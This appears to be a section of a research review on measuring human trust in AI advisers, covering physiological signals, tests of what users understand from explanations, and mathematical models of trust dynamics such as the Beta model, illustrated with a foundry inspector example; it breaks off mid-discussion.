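An eye tracker records where a person looks, usually with a camera and infrared light. Researchers mark areas of the screen and count fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. According to a review by Kohn and colleagues, people who look at an automated system more often are monitoring it and so trust it less. The review recommends eye tracking more strongly than the other bodily measures because it is better established and interferes little with the task.

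Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, cite contrary research in which more and longer fixations indicate engagement and trust. Both interpretations can be right. A driver who keeps looking at the instruments of an automated car is supervising it, while a patient who spends a long time on a paragraph may be absorbing it. An inspector who looks at an explanation for a long time could be doing either, but she may also find it confusing, or it may just be long.

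Pupils widen with mental effort and emotional arousal, and also react to light. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), a study of music recommendations, related pupil size and brain activity to the system's accuracy, the reward listeners expected and the gap between that expectation and what they got. A change in pupil size after a recommendation may therefore reflect surprise, which can change trust but isn't itself a change in trust.

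### Skin conductance and heart rate

Electrodes on the fingers measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweat. Researchers tend to interpret low conductance as comfort and therefore trust. But Kohn and colleagues point out that people sweat from pleasant excitement as well as from stress, anxiety and heavy workload. Workers in a foundry also sweat from the heat.

Chest electrodes or a sensor in a watch can record the heartbeat. A fast pulse can indicate stress or effort. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, tends to be higher when a person is relaxed, so researchers associate it with trust. Attempts to measure trust in automation this way have had limited success. Physical work also affects the pulse, and lifting a heavy casting changes it more than most advice would. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart rate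 variability as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further, and doubt that either will ever correlate more than moderately with trust.

### EEG and fNIRS

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp with millisecond precision. It can pick up surprise when automation makes an error, but blinks and muscle movements disturb the signal. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, participants working with an autonomous system reported their trust whenever they wished. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant because they expected changes in trust to appear differently in each person's brain activity. Each new user would therefore have to supply trust ratings before the model could work. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*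 combined recordings from 62 electrodes with slider ratings from ten people, too few to tell how well a model would work for anyone else.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp and measures oxygenated and deoxygenated blood in the outer part of the brain. An active region usually gains oxygenated blood and loses deoxygenated blood. The headcap can be wireless, so people can wear it while working at a desk. However, changes in blood flow lag behind brain activity by several seconds.

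Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, used fNIRS to study 38 students in 19 teams, each made up of two students and a computer agent. The teams placed pins on a map of Denver to show where crime-prevention resources should go, and earned a bonus for the crimes they would have caught. The two students sat in separate rooms, spoke by video call and saw different crime records, so they had to share what they knew. In each of eight six-minute rounds, the agent followed a script and placed 12 pins of its own, which the students could move but not delete.

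Eloy and colleagues varied the agent's transparency and reliability. With high transparency, the agent justified each pin and listed its certainty as high or medium; with low transparency, it gave no reasons and listed its certainty as unknown. The agent's internal certainty was high for nine of the 12 pins in the high-reliability condition and for three in the low-reliability condition. Participants rated their trust after every round, and the researchers measured reliance as the number of the agent's pins that a participant did not move.

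| Effect of lowering | Transparency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in the agent | −0.30 (p < 0.001) | −0.31 (p < 0.001) |
| Agent's pins left in place, out of 12 | −0.34 (p = 0.09) | −0.32 (p = 0.12) |
| Seconds before moving a pin | −3.7 (p = 0.54) | +13.9 (p = 0.02) |
| Stated trust in the human teammate | −0.13 (p = 0.01) | −0.04 (p = 0.41) |
| Channels with changed oxygenated blood, out of 42 | 4 | 1 |
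| Channels with changed deoxygenated blood, out of 42 | 5 | 0 |

Stated trust fell in both cases, but reliance did not change significantly. One possible reason is that the two students had to agree on where to place pins, so neither student's behaviour reflected only their own trust. Pins that nobody had looked at also counted as accepted.

Eloy and colleagues analysed brain data from 35 participants on two timescales. Over whole rounds, low transparency came with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is associated with mental effort, and less in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is associated with judging other people. The researchers suggest that participants used the dorsomedial region to assess the agent's explanations. But only the high-transparency rounds contained explanations, so the difference may come from reading rather than trust. Low reliability changed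 activity in only one channel, and about two of the 42 channels would reach p < 0.05 by chance.

The shorter-timescale analysis compared the 15 seconds before a participant rejected one of the agent's pins by moving it with similar intervals after pins that stayed in place. The dorsomedial region had more oxygenated blood before rejections when transparency was high (p = 0.01) and when reliability was high (p < 0.01). When reliability was low, the frontopolar area, at the very front of the brain, was less active before rejections (p = 0.05). No region distinguished rejection from acceptance in all conditions. Planning to move a pin could also change brain activity, whatever the participant thinks of the agent.

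Eloy and colleagues say in their abstract that it is feasible to predict from these 15 seconds whether someone will trust the agent, but they didn't train a model to do this, and a difference between averages doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. If the comparison included all 35 people, the strongest result implies that roughly seven in ten had higher average activity before rejecting a pin than before accepting one, and activity before a single decision would be noisier than these averages.

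### Testing models on new people

A model can appear to detect trust when it has only learned to recognise individuals. Suppose a participant with a slow pulse gives high trust ratings, and her data are in both the training set and the test set. The model can then score well by linking her pulse to her ratings. Researchers can prevent this by testing the model only on people whose data were not used to train it.

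Sun and colleagues used gaze, heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature to predict whether people's stated trust in health texts was high or low. Their 40 participants each read 12 texts, half labelled as written by professionals and half as written by AI, whatever their real source. The researchers trained models on all participants but one, tested them on that person and repeated this for each participant. The models were 73% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing, since the researchers had split the trust ratings at the median.

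This is evidence that bodily signals carry some information about strangers' trust. The evidence is weaker for teams, because participants read and rated texts but made no decisions with an AI system. The models may also have partly detected which kind of text a person was reading, rather than trust. Participants trusted AI-written texts more than professionals' texts, and models using the same signals identified the kind of text with 65% accuracy.

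Eloy and colleagues cite a similar test with fNIRS, in which a model detected people's suspicion of a human partner with 76% accuracy in participants it had not been trained on. A system that used either model to adapt its explanations would be wrong about its user about one time in four.

Other recent studies compared different signals. In *PPTP* (2025), 30 people worked with a robot, and a model sorted their trust into three levels. The model was 77.3% accurate using skin conductance alone and 78.5% accurate using all the bodily signals. Adding a record of how well the collaboration was going raised this to 81.1%, a bigger gain than the extra sensors gave. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that facial expressions predicted trust better than skin conductance did. A camera is also cheaper and needs no electrodes, though many workers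 would find it more intrusive.

### What a two-second approval means

Suppose the inspector rejects a casting, sees that the adviser would pass it, and changes her verdict two seconds later. She may trust the adviser, but she may also be tired or in a hurry. If she had passed the casting herself, a quick approval would be even weaker evidence of trust, because she would have had nothing to reconsider. The approval logs of coding agents are ambiguous in the same way. Other records can help to distinguish trust from fatigue or haste.

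| Possible cause | Record to add | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Easy casting | Her first verdict and those of other inspectors | Everyone had already given the same answer |
| Trust | Castings for which she knows there will be no advice | She slows down when she has to decide alone |
| Fatigue | Time since her last break | Approvals get faster late in the shift and slow down after a break |
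| Haste | Length of the queue and production targets | All her decisions get faster when the queue grows |

If the inspector's approvals speed up from six seconds in March to two in June, but her first verdicts, given before the adviser answers, still take 12 seconds, she is probably not just hurrying in general. If her first verdicts have also sped up, from 12 seconds to four, she may be hurrying through everything, or she may trust the adviser so much that she no longer examines castings carefully before it answers. The castings without advice can separate these two explanations, because an inspector who relies on the adviser should slow down when it is absent.

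None of this shows whether a quick approval was justified. To find out, the foundry could occasionally plant a casting with a known defect that the adviser misses, and remove it before shipping. An inspector who approves such castings in two seconds is over-relying, whatever the reason. Planted castings would also give researchers more cases of wrong advice for measuring over-reliance.

Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with self-report. The foundry already collects trust ratings on randomly chosen castings, and it could also ask how sure the inspector was.

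### Privacy at work

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) argues that bodily signals may be more reliable when someone wants to hide a feeling, because people can't easily control them. That is a disadvantage for an employee such as the inspector, who can leave a survey question blank or give a polite answer but can't choose whether to sweat.

Sensors also collect more than a trust study needs. A heart recording can reveal an illness, and a camera that watches the inspector's face also films anyone who stops to talk to her. Eloy and colleagues recorded speech, gaze and skin conductance alongside the brain data, but their participants were laboratory volunteers. An employee may find it hard to refuse when her manager asks to record her.

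Managers could also misuse the results. A model that is wrong about one time in four might label an inspector as distrustful of new technology because she was ill that week. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It isn't clear whether trust counts as an emotion under the Act, so a foundry in the EU would need legal advice before inferring trust from bodily signals.

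Ordinary logs raise some of the same concerns, since a record of every check, delay and override is also a record of the inspector's mistakes. If she learns that fast approvals count against her, she can wait five seconds before clicking, and the timing data become useless. The foundry should keep the study's records out of performance reviews and let inspectors see what it has stored about them. It should start with the decisions the adviser already logs, and add sensors only for a specific question those logs can't answer. Short sessions with volunteers would then be enough, and the researchers could delete the raw recordings once they had extracted the numbers they needed.

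## Tests of what users understand as they gain experience

A log can record that the inspector kept an explanation on screen for nine seconds, but not what she learned from it. To find out, researchers can ask how she feels about the explanation or give her a task she could do well only if she had understood it. The two methods often give different results.

### Satisfaction ratings

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as how far users feel they understand the system. On their scale, users say whether an explanation is satisfying, seems complete, has enough detail and helps them judge when to trust the system. They asked 35 people at a research meeting which of nine draft statements were essential. Many found the only negative statement, about irrelevant details, confusing. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, so answers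 to its different statements agreed well.

Hoffman and colleagues then asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and contained errors. A harder test would be to see whether raters can distinguish a useful explanation from a fluent but empty one.

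Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this by asking 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim their state pension. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answer after each. One group saw only the answers. A second also got empty explanations, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most money. A third got useful ones, for example that people with long lifespans should file later because their monthly payments will be higher. All three groups then did ten new scenarios without explanations.

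| Average error, in years | No explanation | Empty | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Useful explanations led to smaller test errors than empty ones (p = 0.0025), yet both groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The evidence that useful explanations were better than none was weaker (p = 0.07), although the group that received them earned significantly more in accuracy bonuses. The group that saw only the right answers, with no explanation, also improved between practice and test. It improved by 0.36 years, nearly as much as the group with useful explanations, which improved by 0.43 years but was already ahead during practice.

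The relationship between participants' ratings and their test errors depended on the question too. Ratings of enjoyment and satisfaction with the agent were almost unrelated to errors (r = −0.07), while ratings of whether the explanations had helped were moderately related (r = −0.32). But participants saw their errors during the test and filled in the survey afterwards, so some may have inferred from a good score that the explanations had helped.

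### Predicting what the system will do

A more direct test of a mental model is to ask users what the system will do next. In a counterfactual test, researchers change the input and ask what the system would do then. This test is harder to pass from memory, because the user has to know which features of the case affect the system's output.

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used both kinds of question. They showed 48 people footage of a person and a software robot working together in the building game Minecraft. Every two minutes they paused it to ask what the robot would do next, what it would do if conditions changed, and which conditions would produce an action the viewers wanted. A short phrase about the robot's current decision helped viewers understand that decision, but only a decision tree, a diagram of the robot's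 rules with the active branch highlighted, significantly improved their predictions.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a counterfactual test on the language model GPT-4. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question. For instance, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to ask about a sports car. Participants made predictions first without the model's explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their results are much stronger evidence that explanations make people more confident in their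 predictions.

Participants' comments suggest why accuracy rose so little. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also settled the altered question. When it dealt with something else in the question, participants had to guess, and a persuasive but irrelevant detail could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The choice of questions also matters. Without explanations, participants were right on 82% of questions in which only a word such as "some" or "all" had changed, and on 36% of those that overturned an assumption in the original. On the easy questions, they could do well by assuming that the model would repeat its answer, so explanations could help little.

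These tests suit systems that give short, definite outputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended them to longer texts. Explanations helped users predict what a model would put in a news summary, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues think the method may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

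### Separating explanations from experience

An inspector who works with the adviser for months will learn to predict it even if she never reads an explanation. A prediction test therefore needs a comparison that shows how much she would have learned just by watching.

Suppose researchers show a user 40 castings, half with possible cracks and half with possible gas bubbles, and ask her to predict an AI adviser's verdict on each. If the adviser is right 93% of the time and the researchers pick castings at random, she could score about 93% by naming the correct verdict, without knowing anything about the adviser. So the researchers choose castings so that the adviser is wrong on half of each kind, which means naming the correct verdict scores only 50%.

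At work, she sees the adviser's verdict on every casting and later learns whether it was right, but she gets explanations only for cracks. She takes the test before seeing any explanations, after ten castings of each kind, and after a hundred. Each test uses new castings, and nobody tells her the answers.

| Correct predictions | Before | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks (with explanations) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
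| Gas bubbles (without) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Gain from watching outcomes | | 5 points | 25 points |
| Extra gain with explanations | | 15 points | 5 points |

Her improvement on bubbles is an estimate of what she learned from outcomes. Subtracting it from her improvement on cracks gives an estimate of what the explanations added. Here the explanations taught her early what she would mostly have worked out on her own by the hundredth casting. A researcher who tested her only on cracks, before and after a hundred castings, would have credited the explanations with the full 30-point improvement.

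Cracks may be easier to learn about than bubbles, so half of the inspectors should get explanations for bubbles instead. The comparison will also understate the benefit of the explanations if reading about cracks helps an inspector with bubbles. Twenty castings of each kind are far too few to judge one person, because the extra gain of 15 points has a standard error of about 21 points. Averaging over 30 inspectors would reduce the standard error to about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a benefit of 15 points but not one of 5.

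Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction. If the inspector's confidence rises much faster than her score, as it did for Hong and Roth's participants, the explanations may be making her overconfident.

### Spotting errors and describing the system

A user can predict a system's usual behaviour and still miss its mistakes. In what Hoffman and colleagues call a glitch detector task, people look for errors that researchers have planted in an explanation. For example, an inspector might read that her AI adviser measures the thickness of the metal, when it uses only brightness. Researchers should also count the true statements she rejects, because someone who objects to everything will find every planted error. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) describes another approach, in which participants give reasons why an AI system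 might fail. This is closer to what the inspector needs on the job, where she has to identify possible failures herself.

Researchers can also ask users to explain the whole system in their own words, a method called teach-back, or to draw a diagram of it. To score these, Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking an expert's account into single claims and counting how many of them the user also makes. Their example, an expert's account of cruise control, contains six claims, including that a magnet sits on the drive shaft. If an engineer's account of the adviser contained eight claims, and the inspector made three of them in her first week and six in her eighth week, her score would double from 38% to 75%. False beliefs need a separate count because she could add several without lowering that score.

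People learn by explaining things, so an inspector who repeats these tasks every month may understand the adviser better because of the study. Hoffman and colleagues say that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for such tasks, so the other participants can go without doing them and be compared with those who do, to check for this effect.

Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same person. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people controlled a simulated factory well while misunderstanding how it worked. They therefore recommend using more than one method. However, a review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), found that few studies examined mental models directly. It singled out 2007 work by Tullio and colleagues as the richest on how mental models develop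 with experience.

### When preference and performance differ

Even a good prediction test may not show which explanations help people at work. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used two experiments to compare a prediction test with the decision it was meant to represent. Both used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. The system was right 75% of the time and explained its judgments with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

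In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answer. In the other, 102 other people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them received both advice and explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the system** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Share who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Share who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
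| Correct when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the prediction experiment, people were equally accurate with either explanation but preferred the similar meals, so a researcher who ran only that experiment would have chosen the similar meals. People who had to judge the meals preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, but it made them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

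They suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study the system's explanation to predict its answer, but they can judge a meal without it and skip it if it looks like hard work. In a smaller study that supports this, 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, which presumably made them attend to the explanations. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. The inspector's score on a prediction test likewise measures what she can work out when she has to concentrate, and she may concentrate less at the end of a shift.

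The gap between feeling and understanding also appears outside the studies of pensions and meals. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations generally made people feel they understood more, but had mixed effects on tests of their understanding.

A newer experiment with a language model found that explanations could be popular without changing decisions. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) first published it in *Show me the evidence*, which labelled the questionnaire a measure of trust. The correlation between stated and actual reliance in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* comes from the same experiment. In a single session of about 30 minutes, 208 online workers each checked eight factual claims. The model classified each claim as true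 or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group also read why the model had reached its verdict, another read why it was certain or uncertain, and a third got no further explanation. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on, then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none (3.88 and 3.80 out of 5, against 3.32). But the explanations did not significantly change how often participants used the verdict, which was 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Explanations did make people less likely to open every document (55% and 57% did, against 83% without an explanation). The documents may have made up for the missing explanations, so we can't tell from this experiment what explanations do for people who have nothing else to check.

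Participants who trusted the system more said they used its explanations more often (r = 0.26) and the documents less often (r = −0.29). Both relationships are weak, accounting for about 7% and 8% of the variation. Warren and colleagues measured trust only once, at the end, so participants may have read the documents because they distrusted the system, or they may have come to distrust it after the documents exposed errors. One participant gave the first explanation, writing "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

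The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and following advice, but negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These results could all be correct only if the groups differed widely in trust and reliance. They did not, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

People do sometimes prefer better explanations. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that people gave higher ratings to reasoning texts that led other models to the same answer. However, the comparison covered only four combinations of models, and agreement among models does not measure what people understand.

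### Novices and experts

The best explanation may change as a user learns. Suppose an explanation takes the inspector eight seconds to read. If it corrects one verdict in ten during her first week, she spends 80 seconds reading for each correction. If it corrects one in 200 by her twentieth week, she spends nearly 27 minutes. Her questions change too. Hoffman and colleagues list several that prompt people to seek explanations, from how to use a system to why it did not do something else. They suggest a short checklist on which users tick their reason each time they ask for an explanation, which would be an easy way to track this change over months.

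Paleja and colleagues tested the effect of skill in a second experiment, in which 30 people built a house in Minecraft with the robot's help. The robot fetched and crafted materials, and only the person could build. Each participant built the house alone and then three more times with the robot: once without explanations, once with short status phrases and once with the decision tree. The researchers split participants into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built alone.

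Novices finished faster with the status phrases than with the decision tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations, and slower still when the robot displayed more of its reasoning. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot, so reading about it only took time. Yet participants as a whole rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. The tree was also the only explanation that improved predictions in the first experiment, although it did not speed up either group.

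The groups were small, and the researchers created them only after seeing the building times. Even the novices had played the game for at least 20 hours, and the experts were skilled at the game, not at working with this robot. The experiment compares different people at one moment, so it suggests that the inspector may need less explanation after six months but doesn't show that one person's needs change this way.

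Later work offers related evidence but no direct replication. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested how well 18 students understood explanations of a language model's inner workings. Students with more experience with such models scored somewhat higher, but the correlation of 0.30 was not significant, and a sample of 18 could easily miss a real difference.

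Other researchers have used language models as the readers. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, since the stronger one predicted better to begin with. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak readers but harmed strong ones. Paleja and colleagues' result was similar but had a different cause. In the 2026 study, the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled readers who would have done better without them. Models are also poor substitutes for people in these tests. Hong and Roth's model judge matched their human participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

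### Text and exchange

If the same explanation can help a novice and slow down an expert, its quality can't depend on its wording alone. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that the exchange around an explanation, including its timing, its tone and what the two sides said before, also affects how well it works. They propose studying the whole sequence of questions, answers and corrections instead of a single output.

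The argument is supported by scenarios, not data. In one scenario, a student gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time. The repetition doesn't help because she has misunderstood which term to isolate first. A human tutor would have asked what she was thinking. The basic idea predates today's chatbots. Hoffman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction".

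Rong and colleagues report that interactive models had positive effects in the studies they reviewed. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) tested whether the order of an explanation should depend on the reader. People who read explanations of recommendations in an order based on their own history answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 63.9% to 73.0% for three other ways of choosing the order. This is strong evidence that fitting explanations to the reader helps, but weaker evidence for dialogue, because a system can fit an explanation to someone's history, or to an estimate of their mental model, without any conversation.

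The argument also doesn't extend to faithfulness, because a conversation afterwards can't change what the system did, and a good one can make an unfaithful explanation more convincing. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a travel assistant tells a man that it chose a destination because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those remarks affected the choice or whether the assistant mentioned them afterwards to make the explanation sound personal.

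The foundry could test the value of dialogue by letting half of its inspectors question the adviser about its verdicts, while each of the others reads the transcript of a colleague's conversation. Both groups would then predict the adviser's verdicts on new castings. Since both would have seen the same words, better predictions from the inspectors who asked the questions would mean that they had benefited from taking part or from getting answers to their own questions.

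## Mathematical models of how trust changes

If the foundry inspector answers three trust questions every Friday, researchers get one score a week, while she sees about 300 verdicts from her AI adviser. A mathematical model of trust is a rule that connects the two records. It uses the adviser's successes and failures to predict her trust after each verdict.

Such a rule can estimate her trust between ratings, for example on Wednesday. It can also predict Friday's rating, so researchers can test the rule against the rating she gives. And it describes each person with a few numbers, so researchers can distinguish an inspector who loses a lot of trust after every error from one who hardly reacts.

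### Three regularities

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) argues that a good model should reproduce three regularities found in earlier experiments. First, trust depends on its previous value, so an inspector who trusted the adviser at noon will probably still trust it at one o'clock. Second, failures usually change trust more than successes do. Third, trust stabilizes with experience, so an error in the first week lowers trust more than the same error in the sixth month.

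### From smoothing to the Beta model

The simplest rule with the first regularity is exponential smoothing. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and after each outcome move trust *T* a fixed fraction *k* of the way towards it:

new *T* = *T* + *k*(outcome − *T*)

If *T* is 0.60 and *k* is 0.1, a success raises trust to 0.64 and a failure lowers it to 0.54. The failure changes trust more because 0.60 is further from 0 than from 1. Researchers can widen this difference by using a larger *k* for failures than for successes.

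Smoothing doesn't produce the third regularity, because *k* never shrinks. An error lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.72 whether it happens on the tenth casting or the thousandth.

Guo and Yang's Beta model solves this by keeping two running totals, *a* for good experience and *b* for bad. A success adds *ws* to *a*, and a failure adds *wf* to *b*. Trust is then

*T* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The model is named after the Beta distribution, a probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The model treats trust as uncertain and represents it with this curve, whose mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*). The curve narrows as the totals *a* and *b* grow.

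Suppose an inspector starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, and failures count twice as much as successes for her, so *ws* = 1 and *wf* = 2.

| | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.600 |
| After five successes | 11 | 4 | 0.733 |
| After one failure | 11 | 6 | 0.647 |
| After five more successes | 16 | 6 | 0.727 |
| After a sixth | 17 | 6 | 0.739 |

She needs six successes to make up for one failure.

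The first regularity holds because each new total is the old one plus a small amount. The second holds in this example partly because of the weights and partly because trust has further to fall than to rise. When trust is 0.733, a failure lowers it by 0.086, about five times the 0.017 that a success would add. If both weights were 1, a failure would still lower trust by 0.046, nearly three times as much as a success would raise it. With *a* + *b* = 15 and the original weights, successes have the larger effect once trust is below about 0.35, so in this model failures weigh more mainly for people who already trust the system fairly well.

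Trust settles because the totals keep growing. If the adviser is right on 90 of the inspector's first 100 castings, *a* reaches 96 and *b* reaches 24, and trust is 0.80. One more failure lowers it by only 0.013. If the system's reliability is *r*, trust eventually approaches

*r* × *ws* / (*r* × *ws* + (1 − *r*) × *wf*)

In this model, the trust of someone who counts failures double stays below the system's success rate, however long they use it. For a system that is 90% reliable, their trust settles at 0.82. The lower value alone doesn't mean they undertrust the system, because trust ratings and success rates are on different scales.

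The Beta model ignores the order of events, which is a serious weakness in long studies. Ten failures spread over a year lower trust exactly as much as ten failures in the last shift. Suppose the adviser has been right on 93% of 1,000 castings, so that the inspector's trust is 0.87, and the supplier then installs a version that is right only 60% of the time. After 100 castings with the new version, the model still puts her trust at 0.82, whereas smoothing with *k* = 0.1 would have lowered it to around 0.60. Guo and Yang explicitly assume that the adviser's ability is constant. One remedy is to multiply both totals by a number such as 0.98 before each update, so that older evidence counts for less, but then trust never fully settles.

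### Fitting the model to people

The Beta model describes each person with four numbers: the starting values of *a* and *b*, and the two weights. Guo and Yang tested it on data that Yang and colleagues had collected from 39 people. Each participant steered four simulated drones while an automated detector searched the drones' images for threats. The detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

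Guo and Yang left out one person at a time and used the other 38 to form a first guess about that person's four numbers. They then gave the model the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and compared its estimates with the remaining ratings. The typical error (root mean square error, or RMSE) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

The model's error was 0.059 when it received a rating every two trials and 0.085 when it received one every 25. A researcher could therefore ask for about a twelfth as many ratings and lose fairly little accuracy, at least within a single session.

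Two earlier models did worse on the same data. Lee and Moray's time-series model, ARMAV, had an error of 0.101, and Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo had one of 0.139. The comparison favoured the Beta model because Guo and Yang removed behavioural information, such as how often people intervene, that the older models can use. They also didn't compare any of the models with the much simpler forecast that the next rating will equal the last. Since trust depends heavily on its last value, that forecast could be hard to beat.

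### People who learn differently

Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose ratings followed the model; "disbelievers", whose trust was always low; and "oscillators", whose trust swung widely. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) reports the same three groups in a different kind of task. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found them again among 130 people who worked with a less accurate detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time.

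| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Weight of a success (*ws*) | 2.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Weight of a failure (*wf*) | 1.88 | 6.48 | 0.07 |
| Typical error of the model | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Advice followed without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |

The largest group still seems to fit the second regularity, although successes had a slightly greater weight than failures. This group started with average totals of about 232 and 128, or a trust of 0.64. From there, a failure lowers trust by roughly 0.003 and a success raises it by roughly 0.002, a ratio of about 1.5. This rough calculation uses group averages, but it suggests that a single outcome hardly affected most of these people. Across all 130 participants, the average weights were 1.64 for successes and 2.57 for failures. The disbelievers caused this asymmetry, which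 most participants didn't have.

The oscillator group is less informative about how people learn, because it consists of those whose ratings the model predicted badly. Some may have reacted to things the model leaves out, such as how hard an image was, and others may have moved the slider carelessly.

Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's group from seven characteristics, including neuroticism and expectations of automation. They were right for 70% of people in the test set. Since 70% of all participants were Bayesian decision makers, guessing that group every time would have been about as accurate, though it would have missed every disbeliever and oscillator. A foundry would do better to identify an inspector's type from her first few weeks of ratings.

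All these calculations use only a person's own experience with the system. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams, where people also hear about a robot from each other. When a colleague reports how much they trust the robot, the model compares that report with the listener's previous trust and updates the listener's totals. It assumes that colleagues report their trust honestly.

### Hidden states behind visible choices

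Hidden Markov models can estimate trust from a user's decisions, without any ratings. In these models, the user is always in one of a few unobserved states, such as high or low trust, and the probability that they accept advice depends on the state. After each outcome, the user stays in the same state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the latest events.

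Suppose an inspector accepts 90% of advice when her trust is high and 40% when it is low, and that the two states are equally likely at first. She then rejects a piece of advice. A rejection is six times as likely in the low state (60% against 10%), so the probability that her trust is high falls from 50% to 14%. The advice turns out to be right. If learning this moves a low-trust user to the high state 20% of the time, and a high-trust user to the low state 5% of the time, the probability of high trust rises to 31%. The model then predicts a 55% chance that she will accept the next piece of advice.

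Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, fitted a model of this kind to data from 245 online workers. Each worker saw 20 people's profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI system gave its prediction, which was right for 15 of the 20, and the workers learned the answer after each decision. They gained 10 points for each right answer. For each wrong answer, one group lost 5 points and the other lost 20. Li and colleagues tried two to six hidden states and chose three. They then tested the model on workers whose data they hadn't used to fit it.

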